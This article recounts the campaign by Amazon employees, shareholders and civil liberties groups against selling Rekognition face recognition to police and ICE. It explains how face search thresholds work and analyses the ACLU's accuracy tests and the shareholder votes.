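# TechWontBuildIt at Amazon: the campaign against selling Rekognition to police and ICE

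## What Rekognition does and who Amazon sold it to

Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video, and it can search for a face in a stored collection of faces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, launched it in November 2016, and within a year two American police agencies were customers. In June 2018 Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, asking him to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. They also asked him to stop hosting Palantir, a data analysis company that supplied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. Their campaign was part of a wider movement of technology workers who, under the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt, refused to build military, policing or deportation systems. Civil liberties groups, researchers and shareholders made overlapping demands, and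 in June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition.

### How a face search works

A face search starts with a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, and looks for the closest faces in a collection. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes the process as it stood in October 2024. The software locates the face in the photograph, crops the image to the head and turns the face upright. It then converts the crop into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents the face, compares that vector with a stored one, and gives the pair a similarity score between 0 and 100. Amazon designs the score to be high when both pictures show the same person and low when they don't, whatever the lighting, pose or expression. Amazon doesn't provide a collection of faces, so customers have to supply their own, and police forces already have one in their mugshots.

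The customer also chooses a similarity threshold, the minimum score at which the software reports a match. The default is 80, according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* reference page for programmers. Rekognition returns the faces that meet the threshold, most similar first, up to a maximum number that the customer sets. An officer may therefore get several candidates or none. If the threshold is low enough, the search will return somebody even when the person in the photograph is not in the collection.

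Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the software matches photographs of two different people. It also makes the software miss more true matches, because a blurred or badly lit picture of the right person may score below the threshold. Amazon's examples are 95 for checking someone's identity before granting access to an account and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. For police work, AWS recommends 99 and having a person review the candidates. The 99 threshold became central to the later argument over accuracy tests.

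A threshold of 80 means that every candidate on the list scored at least 80. It does not measure how often such candidates turn out to be the right person. That depends on the photographs and on the size of the collection, because each extra face is another chance for a stranger to look similar. If one pair of strangers in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a search through 300,000 faces, each of a different person, will return about three strangers on average. An early report by Route Fifty (2017), a news site for local government, credited the sheriff's system in Washington County, Oregon, with "no less than 80 percent accuracy", but that number was almost certainly the default threshold.

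Rekognition also performs facial analysis, which estimates attributes of a single face, such as gender, age range or whether the person is smiling. Unlike face search, it does not need a collection or identify anyone. Researchers have tested Rekognition on both tasks, but an error rate for guessing gender cannot be used directly as an error rate for face search.

### The sales to police

On 22 May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails between Amazon and two police customers, the Washington County Sheriff's Office and the city of Orlando, Florida. The ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* attributes the release to a six-month investigation using public records requests.

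The county's use of Rekognition was already public. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the sheriff's office, had described it in a guest post on Amazon's own blog, which Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects* covered in June 2017. The emails were news because they showed how closely Amazon worked with its police customers. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, Amazon troubleshot the county's problems, advised it on deployment and offered to put it in touch with a body camera manufacturer. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement to see Amazon's plans for the product, and later cited that agreement to withhold records from the ACLU.

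Washington County used Rekognition for ordinary face searches. Adzima's office uploaded about 300,000 mugshots, some dating back to 2001, and indexed them in roughly three days. It then built a mobile app that let deputies submit a picture, such as a security camera image of a suspected shoplifter, and get back possible matches from the jail's records.

Reports of the price differ, but all the figures are very low for police technology. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* gives the price as either $400 to set up and about $6 a month, or $700 and $7. Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police* puts the monthly charge between $6 and $12. Even at the highest figures, the first year cost less than $900.

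Sources differ on how often the deputies used it. Quartz's *A county using Amazon's facial recognition AI*, working from the released emails, gives about 20 searches a day, while Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) gives "as many as 20". Later records cited by Biometric Update show just over a thousand searches in 2018 by more than 150 officers, mostly for minor crimes. That is about three a day, so 20 seems to describe a busy day rather than an average one. Nobody could say how many arrests followed. The Daily Herald noted that deputies did not have to mention face searches in their arrest reports.

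Orlando tried a more ambitious use of Rekognition, on live video. According to diagrams the city released, its cameras stream footage through a proxy in the city's data centre to Amazon's cloud, where Rekognition compares the faces in it with a watch-list of "persons of interest" and sends an alert when it reports a match. This design checks the face of anyone who walks past a camera, whereas an officer in Washington County started with one suspect's picture.

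Amazon gave the city free consulting. Its contract with the city lists 15 days of a senior consultant's time at $2,600 a day, $39,000 in all, then subtracts the full amount as a "one time adoption incentive". The city had to certify that no ethics or procurement rule barred it from accepting free services. The released documents do not give the watch-list's size.

It is unclear to what extent the Orlando system ever worked. The ACLU, relying on Amazon's account, wrote in May 2018 that it was running in real time on cameras all over the city. Biometric Update's *Documents suggest Orlando police facial recognition pilot training and communication inadequate* reported that documents BuzzFeed News obtained later that year describe a pilot with eight cameras. A police representative said Amazon had not trained officers on what images to upload. The first contract expired in June 2018 and the city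 resumed testing in July, according to Gizmodo. The pilot ended in July 2019. The police department said old equipment and low bandwidth had kept the pilot from ever reaching the image-testing stage.

The ACLU had also asked both places for any record of public discussion before the purchase and for rules on how police could use the system, but neither identified any. One county employee had warned Amazon in an email that the public might get "kind of a Big Brother vibe". Police agencies in California and Arizona had asked Washington County about Rekognition, as had several "fusion centers", offices that pool information among local and federal agencies. The ACLU could not establish how many governments had bought it.

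### Two separate links to ICE

Amazon had two connections with ICE in 2018, and accounts of the campaign often merge them. One was through Palantir, which ran its software on AWS. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained and published ICE emails from June 2016 that discuss a Palantir contract called FALCON with staff of Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates cross-border crime (EPIC 2018). In their letter, Amazon employees argued that ICE relied on Palantir for detention and deportation and that Amazon therefore supplied the infrastructure. Axios' *Amazon under scrutiny for marketing to ICE* (2018) mentions an October 2018 report by several advocacy groups that tied Amazon's cloud to ICE's work. This link did not depend on Rekognition, so Palantir would still have been Amazon's customer if Amazon had withdrawn the face service.

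The other connection was a sales pitch for Rekognition itself. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained Amazon's emails to ICE under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them that October in The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*. ICE officials had met AWS staff in June 2018 at an office of the consulting firm McKinsey in Redwood City, California. On 15 June an AWS salesperson followed up with an email that proposed a one-day workshop on a "big HSI problem", which it did not describe, and listed "Rekognition Video tagging/analysis" among the topics. The salesperson wrote that the company was "ready and willing" to support the investigators' mission, a line also quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon met with ICE officials over facial-recognition system that could identify immigrants* (2018). On 31 July, more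 than a month after the employees' letter, an Amazon representative sent ICE the company's rebuttal of an ACLU accuracy test. Amazon confirmed the talks and said it had presented Rekognition at a McKinsey "boot camp" alongside other companies, then followed up with interested customers, including ICE.

The available records suggest that ICE did not buy Rekognition, although some reference works list it as a customer. ICE told the watchdog group that public procurement data showed no such contract, and its spokesman Matthew Bourke told reporters that it had no current contract with Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Pitches Facial Recognition to Monitor Immigrants*. Both statements come from ICE itself, and its search for records was thin. The group had asked for invoices, licensing agreements and correspondence. In a December 2018 letter, ICE (2018) acknowledged that it had found three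 pages, all from its investigations branch, and it sent the request back for a new search after the group objected that nobody had checked the deportation branch. *Watchdog Group Sues ICE For Records of Facial Recognition Use* (Samsel, 2019) reported that the group sued in November 2019, having filed eight requests with ICE on surveillance and other subjects within a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the commercial and nonprofit face recognition services that seven law enforcement agencies used between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* covers Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm. The seven agencies reported using four services, none of them Amazon's. Homeland Security Investigations used Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs scraped from the web, according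 to Criminal Legal News' *Government Accountability Office Issues Report*. An earlier GAO survey lists Clearview AI and Vigilant Solutions, but not Amazon, for ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Biometric Update's *US federal agencies plan to increase facial recognition use, GAO report says*. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* records that the face recognition app of that name, which ICE agents have carried since May 2025, depends on matching technology from the Japanese company NEC that ICE gets through the border agency.

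Based on the record, Amazon most likely tried to sell Rekognition to ICE and ICE did not buy it. The evidence does not rule out a short trial in late 2018 or early 2019, or Rekognition running inside another vendor's product.

### Where #TechWontBuildIt came from

It is unclear who coined the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt. Technology workers at several companies used it from 2018. The Amazon letter, which Gizmodo printed in full that June, does not contain the hashtag, though it includes the line "We refuse to build the platform that powers ICE". The letter followed protests by workers at Google and Microsoft. Google employees had demanded that the company drop Project Maven, a Defense Department pilot that used AI to analyse drone footage. They largely succeeded. In June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and the company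 published principles for its AI work. At Microsoft, in the same week as the Amazon letter, employees called on the company to cancel its cloud contract with ICE. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the contract, saying it covered only routine services such as email, calendars and messaging.

Like Google's managers, Nadella based his defence on a distinction between providing general computing to a customer and building a tool for a harmful purpose. The Amazon employees rejected this distinction. Their demand about Rekognition resembled the one at Google because it concerned a particular technology and its use. But they also asked Amazon to turn away Palantir, a customer of its ordinary cloud services, because of Palantir's work for ICE. Gizmodo thought this was the first employee letter to make such a demand.

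## How employees and shareholders pressed Amazon

### The June 2018 letter

On 21 June 2018 a group of Amazon employees sent Jeff Bezos a letter with three demands, which Gizmodo published:

1. Amazon should "stop selling facial recognition services to law enforcement".
2. It should "stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and any other Amazon partners who enable ICE".
3. It should adopt "strong transparency and accountability measures", including a list of which law enforcement agencies, and which companies supporting them, "are using Amazon services, and how".

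The employees' main argument against police sales was that the harm was foreseeable. "We don't have to wait to find out how these technologies will be used," they wrote. They pointed to the militarisation of the police, the targeting of Black activists and the growth of a "federal deportation force", and concluded that Rekognition would harm the most marginalised people. Amazon's own marketing gave them some support. In a 2016 blog post quoted by Fortune (2018), the company told customers that they could use Rekognition to "perform visual surveillance".

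The employees' letter objected to who would use Rekognition, so better accuracy wouldn't answer it. But the employees gave no example of Rekognition harming anyone, and they didn't distinguish a sheriff's office looking for a shoplifter from ICE. A ban on all police sales makes sense if Amazon can't tell in advance which forces will misuse the software, or can't see what they do with it afterwards. The employees argued neither point in the letter, though critics of Amazon later raised the second.

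The employees argued that by providing infrastructure to Palantir, Amazon shared responsibility for what that infrastructure made possible, and was therefore "implicated" in ICE's detentions and deportations. They wrote at the height of the Trump administration's "zero-tolerance" border policy, and noted that DHS had sent nearly 2,000 children to mass detention centres since 19 April. They didn't say how much of Palantir's work for ICE ran on Amazon's servers, or whether Palantir could have moved to another cloud. If it could, dropping Palantir would have ended Amazon's part in the deportations but might not have prevented any.

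The employees cited IBM as a precedent, writing that its systems had helped Hitler in the 1940s and that by the time people understood its role, "it was too late". IBM sold data-processing machines, so the comparison fits Amazon's hosting of Palantir better than it fits Rekognition. The employees used it to argue that a supplier that waits for proof of harm will act too late to prevent it. That seems right, but a supplier would still need a way to decide which customers to refuse on suspicion, since almost any government agency could misuse a computer.

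The employees also wanted "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used". The choice could mean as little as the right to move to another project. But a say in how customers used the technology would give employees a share in decisions managers normally make, and they did not explain who would have that say or how they would exercise it.

### Why the Palantir demand went further

Palantir was renting ordinary computing that AWS sells to everyone, so Amazon had no equivalent of the Project Maven contract, which Google could let expire to end its work on that project. To meet the demand, Amazon would have had to judge what Palantir did for its own customers and then cut off all of Palantir's work on AWS, including work unrelated to ICE. The demand also covered "any other Amazon partners who enable ICE", an unknown number of companies.

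Cloud providers have good commercial reasons to resist such a rule. A business that runs on AWS needs to know that it won't lose its servers because Amazon's staff disapprove of one of the business's clients. But if hosting never carries responsibility, a cloud company can profit from any lawful use of its servers, however harmful.

The disclosure demand was partly a way to enforce the other two, since without a list of users nobody outside management could check whether Amazon had met them. It too would have been a large change, because it covered every Amazon service that police used, not just Rekognition.

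### From 100 signatures to the all-hands meeting

The employees posted their letter on an internal wiki page, according to Police Magazine's *Anonymous Amazon Employee Publishes Op-Ed Opposing Sale of Facial Recognition Tech* (2018). Business Insider learned from internal documents that more than 100 people, including some senior engineers, had signed it in June. By October, more than 450 had signed. *Shock, Anger, Disappointment* (2018), by the privacy blogger Dissent, quotes an interview by the journalist Trevor Timm and describes these as signatures on the June letter. Business Insider, however, reported that 450 employees wrote to Bezos "a few weeks ago". Most likely the employees had sent the same letter again with more names.

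Amazon then had over 500,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed, though many of the 500,000 worked in warehouses and had nothing to do with building AWS. A better comparison is the climate letter that Amazon employees circulated the following spring, which nearly 7,700 of them signed, according to Dastin (2019), in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*. About 17 times as many employees signed that letter as signed the Rekognition letter. The Rekognition letter had real support among technical staff, but it never became a mass campaign inside the company.

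In mid-October an anonymous employee, whose identity Medium's editors had verified, published an op-ed on the site. The employee reported that Bezos had not replied to the letter, and repeated the demands about police sales and Palantir. In June the employees had mostly predicted harm, but the employee now wrote that Amazon was selling "a system for dangerous mass surveillance right now". The employee cited the company's boast that Rekognition could search tens of millions of faces, and also the near-absence of public debate or limits on police use. The op-ed gave evidence of what the software could do without oversight, but did not identify anyone it had harmed. According to Privacy International's *Amazon employees protest Amazon's failure to adequately consider human impacts*, the employee also asked for employees to have more oversight of ethical decisions. That request slightly clarified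 the "say" that the letter had demanded.

Managers first answered the employees directly at a company-wide meeting on 8 November 2018. Two employees told Gizmodo that Amazon had screened the questions and provided no microphones. The one question that got through asked what the company was doing about the concerns of employees and civil rights groups over selling facial recognition to governments and police, "including ICE". Bezos passed it to Andy Jassy, who ran AWS. Neither the question nor Jassy's answer mentioned Palantir or a list of police customers, so two of the letter's three demands went unanswered.

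An employee who criticised his reply to Gizmodo asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. This suggests that some sympathetic colleagues may have been unwilling to sign, though it isn't evidence that Amazon punished anyone.

### Management's case

Bezos had already defended government work in public. At a Wired magazine conference on 15 October, a week after Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, an interviewer asked him about defence contracts. "This is a great country and it does need to be defended," he replied, according to AFP's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018). He warned that the country would be "in trouble" if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also quoted him as saying that senior leaders must "make the right decision, even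 when it's unpopular".

UPI presented these remarks as a defence of selling facial recognition to police as well, but his case for supplying the military doesn't justify those sales. A country can need a well-equipped army without its sheriffs needing face search, and the employees had not asked Amazon to leave Pentagon work. Only his view that staff opposition is no reason to give up a government customer applies to police sales too.

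According to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*, Jassy began with Rekognition's benefits, telling staff that customers were using it to stop human trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. He compared it to computers and servers, saying that people had used those for evil too, but nobody would want to abolish them. He said Amazon would cut off customers who broke AWS's terms of service or whom it found to be violating people's constitutional rights. He added that in a democracy it was often the government's role to set rules for technology, and that Amazon would follow them.

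The trafficking and missing-children cases were the strongest part of Jassy's answer, though he gave no figures. A ban on police sales would have ended searches for victims as well as suspects, and the employees never discussed whether that loss was acceptable. Several of his other examples, such as education and secure logins, were irrelevant because the employees had not asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to schools or businesses.

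The comparison with computers is weaker. It's a decent argument for continuing to host Palantir, since servers are general-purpose, but Rekognition's face search has one function, and the employees objected to a particular group of customers using it. Amazon could have stopped selling to the police and kept the product.

His appeal to the terms of service had two problems. One was detecting violations. Kade Crockford of the ACLU asked how Amazon could know that customers were violating its terms if it didn't know how they were using the technology. The other was that the employees were objecting largely to conduct the government considered lawful, including deportation, which a ban on illegal use doesn't prevent. The anonymous employee made this point to Gizmodo by citing Amazon's principle of insisting on the highest standards: "'is this blatantly illegal?' is the lowest possible standard".

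Jassy expanded on his position in a September 2019 interview with the documentary series FRONTLINE. Boghani (2020), in *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*, reports that he would also sell facial recognition to foreign governments, unless US law barred American companies from doing business with them. A customer with a documented record of using the technology illegally or infringing civil liberties would lose access to all of AWS. He put the responsibility on users and said that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing the technology in more than two and a half years.

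The lack of reported misuse is poor evidence that police used Rekognition properly. To report misuse, a person has to know that the police ran a face search, and deputies in Washington County did not have to mention one in their arrest reports. Boghani describes a man facing drug charges in Florida who did not learn that facial recognition had identified him until he deposed the detectives. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if police had to disclose their searches, or if Amazon audited them. Even so, critics had not produced a confirmed case of police abusing Rekognition, and Amazon was still citing the absence of verified reports to shareholders in 2024.

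Jassy had said in June 2019 that he wished the federal government would "hurry up" on regulation. There is a case for leaving such rules to elected lawmakers rather than to 450 employees or one company's executives, but Amazon still had to decide whether to sell Rekognition before the rules existed. Anima Anandkumar, formerly Amazon's principal scientist for AI, told FRONTLINE that companies should act first because policymakers usually understand a new technology less well than the companies developing it. In early 2019 she had signed a letter from AI researchers asking Amazon to stop selling the service to police.

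### How the shareholder route worked

Some shareholders had written to Bezos before the employees did. Nineteen investors, including As You Sow and Walden Asset Management, signed a letter that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018) dates to 15 June. The ACLU delivered it to Amazon's Seattle headquarters three days later, with over 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations. The investors also raised privacy concerns but linked them to money, warning that Rekognition could hurt the share price and increase "financial risk for shareholders", according to the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

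Unlike employees, shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. In December 2018, two groups filed proposals on Rekognition. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York working through the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment, asked for a ban, while Harrington Investments asked for an independent study. Bloomberg's *Activist Shareholders Push Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Software* (2019) credits the nonprofit Open MIC with organising the ban proposal.

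Amazon tried to keep both proposals off the ballot. A company that wants to leave out a proposal can ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to agree that the rules allow it. Nelson (2019), in *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech*, describes Amazon's three arguments. The company claimed that Rekognition, one of 165 AWS services, was too small to matter because it fell below the SEC's threshold of 5% of assets, earnings and sales. It also argued that the proposals concerned its ordinary business, which the rules leave to managers, because they dealt only with potential misuse that its terms already prohibited. Finally, it argued that the proposal for a study duplicated the proposal for a ban. The SEC's staff rejected all three arguments on 28 March 2019, and on 3 April the agency refused to reconsider,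 as Reuters (2019) reported. Shareholders could therefore vote on the proposals, but the decision did not address whether the investors were right about Rekognition.

The Sisters' proposal asked the board to prohibit sales of Rekognition to government agencies unless it concluded, from independent evidence, that the technology did not contribute to "actual or potential" rights violations. Hardly any technology could pass that test, so in practice the proposal was a ban. Harrington's proposal asked for a study of the threat to privacy and civil rights, sales to foreign governments, and the financial risk to Amazon. It would not have restricted sales, so an investor who wanted Amazon to keep selling Rekognition could still vote for it.

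In May 2019 the proposed ban got 2.4% of the shareholder vote and the proposed study got 27.5%. Sister Pat Mahoney, whose order had filed the ban proposal, did not expect it to pass. She told CNN before the meeting that she hoped for "consciousness raising" among shareholders, according to WTVR's *Amazon wins facial recognition vote* (2019).

Bezos controlled 16% of the stock and voting rights, and the board opposed both proposals. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder activist organisation, calculated that a proposal with 32.1% of the overall vote in 2020 had 40.4% when insiders' shares were excluded. At those proportions, a proposal that every insider opposed would need about 63% of the outside vote to win a majority. Bezos's stake made it much harder for the study to pass, but the ban would have failed even without his votes, with only about 3% support.

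### The votes after 2019

The proposed ban did not return to the ballot in 2020. Shareholders voted instead on two requests for reports. From 2021, these were Harrington's request for a study and a wider proposal on "customer due diligence", meaning the checks Amazon makes on its customers. Amazon's filings never use the name Rekognition for these votes, and list the study as a report on "customer use of certain technologies".

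| Year | Rekognition study | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.5% | Ban on government sales: 2.4% |
| 2020 | 32.0% or 32.1% | Second report on customers' use or misuse: 32.1% or 32.0% |
| 2021 | 34.3% | Customer due diligence: 35.3% |
| 2022 | 40.7% | Customer due diligence: 40.3% |
| 2023 | Filed again (no figure) | Customer due diligence: on the ballot (no figure) |
| 2024 | Below about 30% | Customer due diligence: 16.8% |
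| 2025 | Not on the ballot | Not on the ballot |

The 2019 percentages include abstentions in the total, while those for 2020 to 2022 count only votes for and against. For 2020, Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2020) lists 32.1% for a report on customer use and 32.0% for one on "potential customer misuse". Harrington's supporters later gave their 2020 result as 31.9%, which is closer to the figure for the misuse report, though the difference is too small to matter. The 2021 and 2022 results come from Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2021) and *Form 8-K* (2022).

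Shareholder support for the study peaked two years after Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition. Some investors took the suspension as a reason to vote for the study. Anima, an Italian asset manager, wrote that Amazon had acknowledged the risks with its moratorium but hadn't explained what it would do if Congress never acted, according to *Rekognition*, a page in the voting database of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network.

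A large minority vote can still change what Amazon does. The company agreed to a racial equity audit of its hourly workforce after 43% of shareholders had backed a similar request, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon shareholders narrowly approve pay plans for executives* (2022). A proposal for a study of Rekognition won nearly as much support in 2022, but investors were still asking for the study two years later.

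By 2022 the due diligence proposal had expanded beyond face search to any product with "surveillance, computer vision, or cloud storage capabilities", according to ICCR's *Customer Due Diligence* (2022). Including cloud storage brought the investors close to the employees' argument about Palantir, but the investors asked for a report on how Amazon vets such customers and did not ask it to drop any. In 2024 the filers added violations of international humanitarian law to the proposal. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) cites AWS's plan to host a DHS biometric database, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and employees' written concerns about Palantir.

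The vote then fell to 16.8%, according to PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence*. Several factors may have contributed. JLens, a Jewish investor network, campaigned against the 2024 version. The asset manager AllianceBernstein (2023) had voted against due diligence the year before because it thought Amazon's recent actions largely met the request. Support for other shareholder proposals at Amazon was also falling. The most popular ones in 2024 got around 30%, according to GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting*, compared with 49% for the leading proposal in 2022. That general decline probably explains some of the drop, but support for due diligence fell more steeply, by more than half in two years.

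Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists eight proposals that shareholders voted on, and neither of these two is among them. SEC rules may explain why the due diligence proposal was missing. Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* describes the thresholds, which let a company refuse a proposal that has gone to three votes unless it got at least 25% of the vote.

For the 2026 meeting, the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, which had also filed the 2024 due diligence proposal, tried a new wording. They asked the board to identify "instances of misalignment" between Amazon's responsible AI policies and its sales of AI and cloud services (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS*, 2025). In the text published by IPJC (2026), they argue that Amazon's technologies enable the US immigration crackdown. Amazon left the proposal off the ballot, citing the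 resubmission thresholds. The SEC did not rule on the exclusion, whereas in 2019 its staff had forced the votes on Rekognition.

The Baptist group, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and two other organisations responded by urging shareholders to vote against four directors at the meeting on 20 May 2026. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026), the groups opposed these directors because all four were current or former members of the committee that the groups held responsible for excluding shareholder proposals.

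## What the accuracy tests found and how Amazon answered

### The test on Congress

In July 2018, a month after the employees' letter, the ACLU tested whether Rekognition would mistake members of Congress for people in arrest photographs. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition, then searched them with a photograph of each of the 535 members of the House and Senate. The ACLU kept Amazon's default settings, and Jacob Snow, the ACLU lawyer who reported the results, confirmed to BuzzFeed News that the similarity threshold was 80. The test cost $12.33 and returned false matches for 28 members, or 5.2%. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, verified the results.

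Of the 28 false matches, 11 (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched about 10% of the members of colour (11 of roughly 107) and 4% of the white members (17 of roughly 428). If it were equally likely to misidentify members of both groups, a gap this large would occur by chance in only one or two of every 100 such tests, so the gap is probably real. Its size is much less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6% to 17% for members of colour and 2.5% to 6% for white members.

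The gap could also come partly from the collection of arrest photographs. People of the same race and sex are easier to confuse with each other, so if Black people were overrepresented in the collection, Black members of Congress had more potential lookalikes. Snow doesn't give the racial make-up of the 25,000 photographs. The cause of the gap matters to an engineer trying to fix the software, but less to someone it wrongly matches, since real mugshot collections are likely to be skewed in the same way.

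### Searching a larger collection

The 5% false match rate applies only to a collection the size of the ACLU's. The 535 searches involved about 13.4 million face comparisons, so 28 false matches is roughly two errors per million. If *p* is the chance of an error in one comparison, the chance of at least one false match in a search of *N* faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Washington County's collection had about 300,000 photographs, 12 times as many as the ACLU's. At the same error rate, the chance of at least one false match in a search there would be 1 − 0.948^12, or about 47%.

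This calculation assumes that the threshold stays at 80, that the person isn't in the collection and that each comparison is independent of the others. The last assumption is doubtful because some people have faces that the software easily mistakes for others. A larger collection will give those people several false matches each while others still get none, so the true figure could be well below 47%. Police photographs also differ from the official portraits in the ACLU's test, so the calculation is only a rough guide to what a deputy would see.

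False matches are a bigger problem with live video, the use that Orlando tried, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the watch-list. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) gave Congress an example from South Wales, where the police used a system other than Rekognition. The force reported that 91% of the system's identifications were false, and it had stored the faces of more than 2,400 innocent people. Buolamwini noted that American police forces don't publish such figures.

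### Amazon's reply and the 99 threshold

Amazon blamed the ACLU's confidence threshold of 80%. On the day the ACLU published, a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. A day later, Amazon recommended at least 99%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, added that police should treat a match as one input among others. Matt Wood, who led machine learning at AWS, compared rejecting the technology over a wrong setting to throwing away an oven because someone had set the wrong temperature and burned a pizza.

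Wood also reported that Amazon had rerun the test. According to GeekWire, the company compared the photographs of members of Congress with 850,000 faces at a threshold of 99 and got no false matches. That collection was 34 times the size of the ACLU's, so the higher threshold clearly made a large difference. With no errors in 535 searches, the true rate could still be as high as about one false match in 180.

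An outside test supports Amazon on this point. Comparitech, a website that reviews technology products, searched for nearly 2,000 American and British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition made no false matches at a threshold of 95. At a threshold of 90, it misidentified 12 politicians, six of whom were not white, although only about one in eight of the politicians tested was not white.

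Amazon's rerun measured only false matches. Police also need to know how many true matches they would lose at a threshold of 99. A slide from the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which the ACLU obtained, shows one such match, with a score of 96.03. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* pointed out that deputies following Amazon's advice might never have seen it.

The ACLU answered that Amazon had moved its threshold from 80 to 95 to 99 within 48 hours. Snow told BuzzFeed News that Amazon's website still recommended 80 for recognising human faces, and that the company made no effort to ask customers how they were using the software. The Project on Government Oversight's *About-Face* later cited a fourth threshold, 85, from an earlier post on Amazon's own blog. The post, published with a police customer, used it in an example of identifying persons of interest.

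### The thresholds police used

The ACLU of Northern California had said when announcing the results that the ACLU's test mirrored the way the Oregon sheriff used Rekognition. In early 2019 Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office which threshold it used. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied. According to POGO, the county's system showed deputies the five closest faces, however low their scores.

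The calculations about thresholds don't apply when the software returns a list of five faces. Unless the collection holds several photographs of the suspect, at least four of the five faces belong to other people, and all five do if the suspect has never been booked into the county's jail. The deputy's judgement is the only safeguard. The sheriff's office accepted and defended this. Its spokesperson said the office had never viewed the results as "matches", only as leads, and that its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone.

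That is a coherent defence of the county, but it doesn't help Amazon much. Amazon had dismissed the ACLU's results because the ACLU ignored the 99% threshold, but Amazon's only known police customer ignored it too. Amazon told Gizmodo that failing to use the 99% threshold was not irresponsible, and declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers chose. AWS said it had worked with the county on the system's design, including the "proper use of confidence levels". An AWS spokesman wrote on Twitter that the police were willing to accept lower confidence in return for more leads.

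Soon afterwards Amazon published policy guidelines that recommended, but did not require, that police always use a threshold of 99 for identification or wherever the use could threaten civil liberties. Amazon was right that a score of 80 is weak evidence of identity, but neither its rerun at 99 nor the ACLU's test could show how well Rekognition worked in Washington County. Deputies there had searched with sketches of suspects and photographs of dead bodies, Biometric Update reported, and neither side had tested searches like those.

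### The 2019 tests

The ACLU repeated the test twice in 2019. In August it searched for all 120 members of the California legislature, to support a bill that would ban face recognition in police body cameras. In October its Massachusetts branch searched for 188 professional athletes from four New England teams. Independent experts verified both sets of results. The last two columns of the table show the results of the calculation above for each test.

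| Test | False matches | Photographs in collection | Errors per million comparisons | Chance of a false match among 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2018 | 28 of 535 (5.2%) | 25,000 | 2 | 47% |
| California legislators, 2019 | 26 of 120 (21.7%) | 25,000 | 10 | 95% |
| New England athletes, 2019 | 27 of 188 (14.4%) | 20,000 | 8 | 90% |

The California rate was four times the rate for Congress, though both tests used a collection of the same size. Rekognition's error rate at a given threshold evidently varies, so the estimate of "nearly half" for Washington County could be much too low or too high. The people and photographs differed between the tests, and the software had probably changed as well, since AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018) promised "higher accuracy face matches" that November. A new version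 may also score faces differently, which would change what a threshold of 80 means. The update had not made the default setting safe for searching mugshots, though the results don't show that Rekognition got worse.

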